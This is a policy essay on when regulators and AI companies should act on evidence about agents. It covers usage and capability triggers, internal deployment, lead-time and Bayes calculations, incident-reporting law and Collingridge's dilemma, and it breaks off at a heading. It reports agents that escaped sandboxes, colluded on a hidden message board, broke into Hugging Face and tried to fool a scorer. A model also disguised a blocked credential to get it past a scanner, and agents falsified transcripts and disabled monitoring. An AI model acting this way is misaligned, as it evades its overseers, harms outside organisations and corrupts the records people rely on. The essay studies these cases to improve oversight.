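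Yue had also tested the agent, but even 1,000 successful runs on a small inbox would not have revealed a fault that appeared only on a large one. A test on a copy of the full inbox might have revealed it. Letting the agent read but not delete emails would have prevented the damage without any test, because that limit doesn't depend on the agent remembering an instruction. A regulator looking at usage figures would have seen one more user and some routine email actions.

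Many companies impose such limits. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave agents read-only access or made them work through software that hid the live system. But 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data, and the interviewed teams put output quality ahead of security.

Two incidents are too few to show how common excessive permissions are. Anthropic's API data offer a hint, because people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving each step is impractical when a task has hundreds, so people may supervise least on the tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot. Claude Code partly makes up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though it may not ask at the right moments.

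Some agents can have too much freedom even if agents on average could handle much more than they are given. If 99% of a million agents have less freedom than they could handle, up to 10,000 could still have too much.

### A stronger model overnight

An agent can also become more dangerous without any change in its permissions or use. Suppose 40,000 companies have a bookkeeping agent that can read invoices, prepare payments and operate a browser. Browser access worried no one because the agent got stuck on unfamiliar forms on the bank's website. Then the agent's maker switches it to a stronger model, which can complete those forms and also get money past the bank's fraud checks. The next day, the number of users, their permissions and the daily payments are unchanged, but a criminal who takes over one of these agents can do far more with it.

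A forecast based on new customers gradually signing up would miss this. If 500 companies a month bought the stronger agent as a new product, it would take 80 months to reach 40,000 companies, whereas the upgrade reaches them all in one night. A regulator has less time to learn from the first few users when the installed base is larger.

There is little direct evidence of how often such upgrades happen or how much they change. Pan and colleagues did find conditions that make upgrades easy. Seventeen of the 20 teams they interviewed used closed models, and 14 used models without training them further. Teams preferred to steer a model with written instructions, partly because this approach is less likely to break when the model changes.

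Upgrading the model can break an agent. Developers adjust the agent's instructions, software and tests to one model's behavior, so a more capable replacement may work worse. Some teams kept older models running alongside new ones for this reason. Companies that build their own agents may therefore test new models first and upgrade at different times. A sudden change across all deployments is more likely when one company controls both the agent and the choice of model.

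Deployment indicators may improve after an upgrade. If the new model sends one payment in 20,000 to the wrong account instead of one in 10,000, complaints halve even though the agent has become more useful to a criminal. Anthropic's data also suggest that users would take time to react, since the longest turns in Claude Code didn't jump with new releases. As people saw the new model succeed, they might gradually switch off confirmations, so exposure would rise months after the upgrade.

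To catch the change in time, someone has to run a capability evaluation before an existing agent switches to a new model, and the rule requiring the evaluation must treat that switch as a new release. The test also has to use the permissions existing agents hold. A model tested without a browser might look safe for a bookkeeping agent that has had browser access for years. To design the test properly, the developer therefore needs a deployment indicator, an up-to-date record of the permissions customers' agents hold.

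The agent's maker could also upgrade 1% of customers first. If each of those 400 companies makes 25 payments a day, the maker gets data on 10,000 payments a day, which is enough to notice common faults within days. But it would learn nothing about the agent's ability to get past fraud checks unless one of those companies, or someone who had broken into a company's agent, tried to get past them.

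## Agents used inside AI companies

A developer's staff run agents on a new model before any customer can use it, sometimes with access to source code, internal networks and a lot of computing power. This internal deployment doesn't show up in customer numbers, downloads or revenue. A regulator who watches only those figures can't see the most capable agents until their release, and never sees a model that the company doesn't release. Yet OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

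### Thirty thousand agents at once

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal platform. If that many ran around the clock, they would run for a total of 720,000 hours a day, as many hours as 90,000 people working eight-hour days. They would still reach no more people than Anthropic employs, so a trigger set at a million users would not apply to them.

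Anthropic also reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, so the figure doesn't measure how much research runs without them. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models did the rating, which warrants some suspicion. The February figure partly addresses this, because a model that wrongly credited Claude with leading 5% of other work would have reported about 5% that month. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, such mistakes must have been rare in February. They could have become more common since, because it's harder to say who led a project when a researcher and an agent have passed it back and forth for weeks.

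Supervision doesn't automatically keep pace with this growth. The Decoder reported in June that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

Outsiders can study how AI companies use agents internally if the companies let them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies also shared unpublished information about how they used those models. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's knowledge, but couldn't have made these deployments highly robust.

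### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a good test of both kinds of trigger. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents escaped their isolated environments, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Most of the activity came from a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used and the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, but in a test setup with reduced safeguards.

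Two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

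A trigger based on customer use would not have fired, because the research model had no customers and customer use of Sol would not have shown what the agents under test were doing.

The capability thresholds then in force didn't help either. OpenAI's High level mainly governed releases, and this model was never going to be released. The Critical level also covers development, but OpenAI did not announce that Astra might have reached it until 27 days after the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. The harm also happened during the test meant to show how dangerous the model was, so safeguards that depended on the result would have come too late.

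A better capability trigger could have worked. The research model was comparable in scale to Sol, whose hacking ability OpenAI could already measure. OpenAI could have assumed that any new model of that size was at least as capable as Sol and required stronger isolation before the first test. But it would also have had to foresee that the agents would cooperate.

### Warnings before the break-in

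A trigger based on agents' behaviour inside OpenAI could have fired weeks earlier. On 8 May, an agent with an impossible task tried to get around the block on internet access and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and around then an internal team noticed both the forbidden internet access and the messages between agents. If OpenAI had had a rule to stop every run connected to the same service after the first confirmed case of an agent getting past a network block, it would have had about 46 days of lead time, the time between a trigger firing and the harm it is meant to prevent.

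OpenAI had two more chances to act before the break-in. On 27 June, 14 days before it, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, six days before the break-in, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared service that supplied the agents with software. Staff took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents, which were still looking for ways out, began escaping through a different flaw.

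Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance in early July, although other staff had seen it. A trigger therefore also has to specify who must be told about a warning and who has the authority to stop a run.

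The right warnings are easy to pick out in hindsight. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has said that the break-in was one of 80 known incidents at OpenAI. If the company had stopped all testing for two days for each incident, it could have lost up to 160 days of testing. This is a good argument for stopping only the runs that share the affected model or service. Such a pause would still have covered the agents that reached Hugging Face.

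Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were involved until 20 July, after an alarm about other activity on its own network.

### A pause that worked, for staff use

OpenAI paused internal use of one model because of its behaviour, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The model was designed to work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI had given staff limited access to it. In one internal test, the model was told to post results only on the company's Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions asked for results on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to post them there. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. Earlier models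 usually gave up at such obstacles, and OpenAI's tests before deployment hadn't captured this kind of failure.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also added a monitor that can pause a session and that examines the whole sequence of an agent's actions, since each step may look harmless on its own. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

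The pause shows how useful deployment evidence can be, even with few users, when someone watches the agent closely. But OpenAI hadn't set a threshold in advance. Staff decided to act after seeing something alarming, and they might have decided differently under more pressure to finish a project.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. Internal rules that apply only to staff using agents for their work would not have covered the ExploitGym runs, so the rules should also apply to training and testing.

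### What a company could count

Agents that a developer uses internally should be easier to measure than agents that its customers use. The developer runs the model and most of the tools, assigns the permissions and keeps the logs, so nobody has to match records from separate organizations, such as an accounting firm and a bank. Customers' privacy is also less of an obstacle.

Agent-hours are probably the simplest measure, because the systems that allocate computing power already record much of the necessary data. But a total isn't enough, because it doesn't show how long each run lasted. A thousand agent-hours could be 50 runs of 20 hours or 10,000 runs of six minutes, and the long runs deserve more attention. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had harder tasks and did more reasoning.

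A company could also separately count the hours that agents run without its normal production safeguards. After the break-in, OpenAI tested how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. These are OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, but even with a tenfold difference, one unprotected hour would carry as much risk of such an attack as ten protected hours. Some unprotected hours are unavoidable when testing a model's maximum ability, so those tests need strong isolation instead.

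A count of permissions would cover agents that can reach the company's trained models, change its monitoring systems or connect to other companies' networks. OpenAI reported in October that internally deployed agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Bonta's complaint as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An agent's listed permissions can understate what it can reach. The ExploitGym agents had no direct internet access, but they could use the software service, which could reach the internet. The company therefore needs to work out what each agent could reach through everything connected to it.

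The number of unreviewed agent actions can grow much faster than the total. Suppose reviewers can check 20,000 changes to a company's code each week and agents make 25,000, so 5,000 go in unchecked. If the agents' output doubles to 50,000 and the number of reviewers stays the same, 30,000 go in unchecked, six times as many. A trigger set at 10,000 unreviewed changes a week could require the company to slow its agents down or add reviewers. The company would have to define how thorough a review must be, because otherwise changes that someone only glanced at would count as reviewed.

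The share of research that agents lead is less suited to an emergency trigger. A rise from 26% to 40% wouldn't show that anything had gone wrong, but it might mean that staff understood less about how the next model was developed. A reasonable response would be to run a new capability evaluation and check how well people were supervising the agents. Companies would also need to report the total number of projects, because the number led by agents could double while their share stayed the same.

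Serious misbehaviour is the most direct warning but the hardest to count fairly, because a company that improves its monitoring will find more incidents and look worse than one that hardly checks. OpenAI, for instance, found more cases of cheating in past training after searching millions of runs for it. A low total therefore shouldn't justify lighter safeguards. The sensible threshold for the worst behaviour, such as getting out of an isolated environment or switching off a monitor, is one confirmed case.

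The counts also depend on accurate logs. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may concern different records, but either way a company should count from logs that agents can't write to.

### What the law requires

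California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also cover how they review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" in-house, a term the law doesn't define.

The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. In 2026, the first known attempt to get around the internet block came 64 days before the Hugging Face break-in, so the whole sequence could have fallen between two quarterly summaries.

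SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" faster, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

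The Hugging Face break-in fits best under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The law exempts tests designed to bring out such deception. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exemption might not apply. But a lawyer could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and posed no greater risk of catastrophe. A legal trigger for internal agents would be clearer if it covered any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems.

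California has since sued OpenAI. Attorney General Bonta's November lawsuit alleges that inadequate security and monitoring of OpenAI's tests created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Lawsuits can change how a company behaves, but they are filed after the harm has happened.

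New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin only when the company learns of the incident.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to assess and reduce severe risks throughout a model's life. They also agree to tell the EU's AI Office how they use a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the Act's duties for models depend largely on whether a company puts the model on the EU market. According to the Act's preamble, these duties shouldn't apply to a company's own model used for purely internal processes, provided the processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's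 rights.

A research prototype that never goes on sale could therefore escape most of these duties. This would be reasonable if internal use stayed internal, and chemical law similarly has lighter duties for some substances that stay contained. However, containment can fail, as it did with the agents that reached Hugging Face.

### What outsiders may see and publish

On 14 October 2026, METR proposed terms for outside assessments of how well models align with their developers' intentions. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access. Private interviews could matter a great deal because the OpenAI team that saw the message board in May knew something that the leaders handling incidents in July did not.

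In July, METR set out what investigators of an incident would need to know. According to The Decoder, this included which models and safeguards were involved, whether particular training had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Its August investigation of the break-in did not cover the earlier incidents in training. The main evidence about their role therefore comes from OpenAI, which found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

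Companies have real reasons to limit what outsiders see. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information would help malicious actors, and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Even a weekly count of agent-hours could reveal to a competitor how much computing power a company uses for research. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* adds that companies worry about evaluators taking secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Having an employee in the room would protect secrets, but interviews would no longer be private.

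To judge the risk, an evaluator may need the information a company most wants to protect. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October meet much of METR's proposal. Six METR employees get company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators are starting with narrower terms.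 For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, and its work includes checking whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's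 chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

The agents were running commands at Hugging Face about three days after they reached the internet. An evaluator who publishes after four months can't give a warning in time, so the company's own monitoring has to detect such behaviour and stop the run within hours. Evaluators can test whether it would, for example by staging an escape without warning the staff on call.

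## Acting early on weak evidence or late on strong evidence

The earliest signs that an agent is dangerous leave the most time to respond, but many turn out to be wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. A trigger has to fire earlier when exposure grows quickly or the response takes a long time, and a warning should count for less when warnings of that kind are often false.

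### The doubling-time formula

Suppose a regulator decides that banks can cope with at most eight million unapproved agent payments a week. If it waits for payments to reach that level before ordering a 24-hour hold on payments to new payees, use will keep growing while officials write the rule and banks change their software. If exposure doubles every *d* months and the response takes *R* months to work:

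growth before the response works = 2^(*R*/*d*)

With *d* = 4 and *R* = 12, exposure doubles three times, to eight times its initial level. The threshold must therefore be one eighth of the tolerable level, or one million payments a week.

*R* has to cover the whole delay, including the wait for usage figures. If providers report once a quarter, payments could pass one million up to three months before the figures show it. *R* would then be 15 months and the factor over 13.

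The result is also sensitive to *d*. If payments double every three months instead of four, they grow sixteenfold in a year, and will reach twice the tolerable level if the regulator set the threshold at one eighth of it. The number of public payment servers that Stein counted doubled about every 2.6 months. Nobody knows whether payments grow that fast, but if they do, the threshold would have to be about one twenty-sixth of the tolerable level.

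A low threshold produces false alarms because growth often stops. If use has an 80% chance of each further doubling, an agent that reaches one million payments has only a 51% chance of ever reaching eight million. A regulator that responds at one million to a problem that arises at eight million would therefore act unnecessarily nearly half the time.

Capability triggers need a similar margin. In its framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Google DeepMind promises an "alert threshold" for when a model may reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. If scores rise five points a month and the company tests every three months, the alert threshold must be at least 15 points below the dangerous score, and lower still if the safeguards take time to build.

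### What a positive test should change

Suppose developers submit 1,000 payment agents for testing, and 50 of them (5%) can get stolen money past a bank's fraud checks. The test has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 45 of those 50. It also flags 20% of the 950 harmless agents, which makes 190 false alarms. Only 45 of the 235 flagged agents, about 19%, are dangerous.

If a better test has the same sensitivity but a false-alarm rate of 2%, it flags only 19 harmless agents. Now 45 of 64 flagged agents are dangerous, about 70%. Bayes' rule gives the same results for a single agent, starting from the prior, the probability of danger before the test:

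P(dangerous, given a flag) = (prior × sensitivity) ÷ [prior × sensitivity + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate]

Whether a result justifies a response depends on how much the response costs and how much harm it would prevent. Suppose holding an agent back for three months costs $50 million and prevents $100 million of theft if the agent is dangerous. The delay is worth it if the chance that the agent is dangerous is 70%, because it then prevents $70 million of theft on average, but not if the chance is 19%, when it prevents $19 million. A cap on payments to new payees that costs $5 million and prevents half the theft is worth it even at 19%, because it prevents $9.5 million on average.

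The 19% result also justifies running the better test. If an agent fails both tests, the probability that it is dangerous rises to about 91%, provided the tests don't go wrong for the same reasons. They may well do so, because a model can appear dangerous when it has memorised similar tasks, as Karnofsky (2024) warns in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. If both tests draw on the same published cases, the second adds little evidence.

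A negative result from the first test, however, is almost as reassuring as one from the better test. Of the agents the first test clears, 0.7% are dangerous, compared with 0.5% for the better test. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an essay about biological weapons, describes this asymmetry between positive and negative results. A model that can't answer hard biology questions probably can't help a terrorist much. If it can answer them, it may still be unable to help an amateur whose experiment has gone wrong, and decision-makers may find the evidence too weak to justify costly measures.

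But how reassuring this is depends on the test's sensitivity. If the test caught only 30% of dangerous agents, 4.4% of those it cleared would be dangerous, barely below the 5% before testing. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could cause tests to miss more dangerous agents. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) adds that evaluators have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. That is especially hard with an open model, since attackers can study it as closely as evaluators can.

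Nobody knows the real priors or error rates this precisely, and people who agree on a test's error rates can still disagree about what to do if their priors differ. After a positive result on the better test, someone who started with a 1% estimate of danger should move to 31%, while someone who started at 20% should move to 92%.

### Six signals compared

The table roughly orders the signals a trigger could use by how much time they usually leave to respond, from most to least.

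| Signal | Time it usually leaves | Strength as evidence of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor abilities | Potentially several model generations | Weak if present, strong if absent |
| Publication of tools | Months before wide use | Weak, because people may never use the tools |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Weeks or months, if the developer tests before release | Weak for easy tests, strong for realistic ones |
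| Wide use | Until exposure reaches the tolerable level | Weak, though it is strong evidence of exposure |
| Near misses | Anything from hours to months | Strong, if someone records them |
| Incidents | None for the first victims | Usually strongest, though people may dispute the cause |

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) takes the idea of precursors from nuclear safety, where engineers trace the chain of events that could lead to an accident. One of its examples is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't share. In this chain, the model first becomes able to reason about itself, then to reason about oversight, and finally to deceive evaluators under close supervision.

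A dangerous model must have the precursor, so its absence is very reassuring if the test is sound, but finding it is much weaker evidence of danger. For example, if 60% of harmless payment agents can keep track of many account balances, finding that skill in an agent raises the probability that it is dangerous only from 5% to 8%.

Precursors also help only if developers report them promptly. Pistillo and Stix found that companies tended to disclose capabilities at release or later. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish its safety findings until August. How much warning precursors give also depends on how smoothly AI improves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts few large jumps in capability as long as inputs such as computing power grow steadily, but it says overall progress may speed up. Faster progress would leave less time between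 precursors.

Deployment indicators sometimes appear before capability test results. A developer can publish a payment tool before any model can use it reliably, so a regulator may see signs of future exposure before there is a dangerous agent to test. Agents' actual behaviour can also come before a test finding. OpenAI's agents got past a network block in May 2026, over two months before the company announced that Astra might have reached its Critical level. Some faults appear only in use because nobody thought to test for them, as with the agent that lost its instructions while working in a large inbox.

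Deployment data are not always stronger evidence than capability evaluations. Astra's working attack on a well-protected browser is better evidence of danger than ten million downloads of a hacking tool, which might come mostly from security students and automated scripts. Reid and colleagues describe risk factors, a weak kind of deployment evidence, as properties of a system that make failure more likely but are not themselves failures. A company can have several risk factors and still run its agents successfully, so they are a reason to look more closely.

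Near misses are more informative. If a bank's last check stops an agent from laundering $2 million, the regulator knows the agent got past all the others. But a lack of near misses is reassuring only if someone would have noticed them. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to interrupt agents, points out that a decline in warning shots could mean risk has become harder to observe. Suppose a dangerous agent would cause a visible near miss in 80% of months and a harmless one never would. A month without a visible near miss then lowers the estimated probability that an agent is dangerous from 5% to about 1%. If a dangerous agent would hide nine in ten of its near misses, the same month lowers the estimate only to 4.6%.

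Incidents come last partly because of how laws define them. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require harm to have occurred before a developer must report. But a developer might see its model help someone with a chemical weapon and never learn what that person did next. The paper proposes that developers raise the alarm before any harm occurs if three conditions all hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the result.

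### The "too late" objection

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the main objection to deployment triggers. It argues that measures such as user numbers track a model's abilities even less well than training compute does, and that many of them become available only after release, too late to catch some dangers. The objection clearly holds for a criminal who needs only one account to do harm.

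The usual answer is to respond in stages, taking cheap, reversible steps on weak early signals and costly ones on stronger signals. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) reserves tripwires, his term for capability thresholds that demand strong safeguards, for measures that are expensive or need long preparation. Companies can adopt quick, cheap measures as soon as a risk seems somewhat plausible. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) draws on a risk-management guide from the University of California, Berkeley, that similarly recommends several tiers of risk below the intolerable level. Transformer's own proposal is also staged, since high training compute would only oblige a developer to test its model, and any restrictions would depend on the results.

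If the payment agent shows a precursor ability, or the number of published payment tools surges, the regulator could request usage figures and ask banks to build the 24-hour hold without switching it on. If the cheap test is positive, the regulator could temporarily cap payments to new payees while an outside laboratory runs the better test. If that test is also positive, the developer would have to hold back the release or verify every user's identity.

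The first stage matters mostly because it shortens *R*. If banks have already built the hold and can switch it on in one month, exposure grows by 19% before the response works, instead of eightfold. That gives the regulator time to wait for better evidence.

This approach suits fraud well. Karnofsky thinks early incidents might lead banks to invest in better detection before losses grow very large. Usage data would arrive too late to help the first victims but soon enough to protect most of the others.

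Early steps can also produce evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that governments should first make it easier to identify and study AI risks. They warn that demands for strong evidence can serve to delay regulation, as they did in the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes the opposing point that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive. Both are good reasons to start with reporting and testing, which do little damage if the worry proves unfounded.

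A temporary cap needs an expiry date, because even a small burden can become a large one if nobody lifts it. But the regulator can reverse a cap more easily than it can reverse the growth in agent use it allowed while waiting, because businesses that have come to depend on agents will find it costly to give them up.

### When the first occurrence is a catastrophe

An agent that could guide an amateur through making and releasing a pandemic virus is a much harder case. There may be no near misses before the first incident, which could kill millions. The doubling-time formula doesn't help either, because the tolerable number of successful uses is zero, so a trigger set at one eighth of that number would also be zero.

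The strong evidence then has to come from tests. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes a possible gold standard, in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus with either an AI mentor or only the internet. Each participant gets $50,000, a secure laboratory and perhaps three months. Karnofsky calls the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice "limit evals". He argues that if a model does well on one, its developer should assume a strong possibility that the model is dangerous, because no better test remains.

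Even this test can miss a serious danger. If 30 people have the AI mentor and each has a 5% chance of success, there is a 21% chance that none of them succeeds. A 5% success rate would still be alarming if hundreds of malicious people could use the model.

Cheap steps such as reporting wouldn't protect anyone during the three months of testing, so the developer has to decide whether to delay the release. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of damage on average, and that the delay costs $500 million. The delay is worth it if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 5%, so the 19% probability from a weak test is enough to justify it.

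This delay is expensive, but the developer can still release the model later. Publishing an open model's weights costs almost nothing, and the developer can't take them back afterward. The staged response therefore works for this kind of risk only if the developer finishes the tests before giving outsiders access.

Companies have taken a middle course. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Adding safeguards was quicker than waiting for a definitive trial, but it protects people only if determined users can't get around them.

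Holding back a release doesn't contain an agent that escapes its developer's control during internal use, so preparation for this risk has to start even earlier. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that waiting until the danger is clear might not leave enough time to solve the technical problems and build the capacity to govern such systems. This warning concerns scenarios in which progress is extremely rapid and many models only appear to share their developers' aims.

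### False alarms and ignored alarms

With the weaker payment test, four out of five alarms are false. Managers who have delayed several harmless products may start to ignore its alarms. If they act on only half of them, a test that catches 90% of dangerous agents leads to action against 45% of those agents. A stricter test that catches only 70% leads to action against more of them if managers always act on it. This argument rests on arithmetic, and there is little direct evidence of how quickly AI companies or regulators lose patience with false alarms.

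Adding tests can make false alarms more likely. If a company runs 20 independent tests, each with a 2% false-alarm rate, a harmless model has a 33% chance of failing at least one. The company should therefore decide beforehand which results, or how many of them, justify a costly step.

False alarms also affect whether people accept a rule as legitimate. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* cites an argument by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They consider justification especially important when a policy imposes large burdens that fall unevenly. A developer that has to delay a product for months can fairly ask for stronger evidence than a 19% probability, unless the possible harm is extreme.

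A trigger can also lose credibility when nobody responds to it. *Retroactive if-then commitments* argues that AI has already crossed, or nearly crossed, lines that people might have drawn in 2020, such as behaviour that looks deceptive, and that companies should therefore pause development. But nobody made those commitments, and someone writing in 2020 would have known less about which behaviours matter, which weakens the argument. Anthropic gave a better reason to doubt such triggers in 2026, when it dropped the conditions under which it had committed to halt development.

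If a regulator caps agents' payments and no wave of money laundering follows, the alarm may still have been correct. The regulator can check by having the laboratory finish the better test while the cap is in place. If the test shows that the agents can't launder money, the regulator can lift the cap, publish the mistake and use it to correct the false-alarm rate it assumes next time.

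## Why control is harder after wide adoption

A trigger based on wide use may fire only after thousands of companies depend on an agent. By then, withdrawing it is slow and expensive.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his conclusion that by the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

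*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes one of Collingridge's examples, the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could predict how cars would affect air quality. Today the effects are easy to see, but so many other technologies have developed around the car that changing it means changing them too.

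Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could easily correct rather than rely on better forecasting, which he didn't expect to solve the problem. A decision is easy to correct if people would discover a mistake quickly and could undo it at little cost. This favours small units over large ones, low fixed costs, and several alternatives over one. He studied nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle as examples of inflexible technology. By his standard, a company that first lets an agent pay only bills under $500, and keeps a second supplier, has made a better decision than one that replaces its whole accounts department at once. In exchange for this flexibility, it gives up some of the savings from scale.

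A trigger based on wide agent use gives a regulator good evidence at the point when acting on it is hardest. Responding also takes longer once an agent is entrenched, so a regulator that measures the response time for the lead-time formula while the agent is new will underestimate it and set the threshold too high.

### How companies come to depend on an agent

Suppose a company receives 16,000 supplier invoices a month, and a clerk needs six minutes for each. That is 1,600 hours of work, enough for ten clerks. Two years after buying a payment agent, the company has only two clerks left, who can process 3,200 invoices a month. If it loses the agent and needs three months to hire and train eight more people, 38,400 invoices will go unpaid in the meantime.

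The remaining clerks may also have forgotten how to settle a disputed invoice, or never learned. The company may have promised to pay its suppliers within two days in return for a discount. Some of those suppliers may have replaced their own billing staff with agents that deal directly with the company's agent, so losing one agent would disrupt work at other companies too.

An order from a regulator makes this worse because it affects every customer at once. One company can probably find eight clerks in three months, but 5,000 such companies would be looking for 40,000.

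Expectations can add to the dependence. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners built power stations to meet generous forecasts of demand, and consumers then used more because of the extra supply, which helped make the forecasts come true. Similarly, companies that expect agents to take over payments could stop training clerks, and would then need the agents.

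Customers in this position and the company that sells the agent both have good reason to oppose restrictions. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how a growing technology gathers groups with an interest in keeping it. Competition strengthens their case, since a company that gives up its agent while its rivals keep theirs has higher costs than they do. It is hard to say how strong these effects will be for agents. Research on past technologies is of limited help because, as *Technologies in Decline* points out, scholars have mostly studied how technologies emerge and paid little attention to how societies give them up.

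### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

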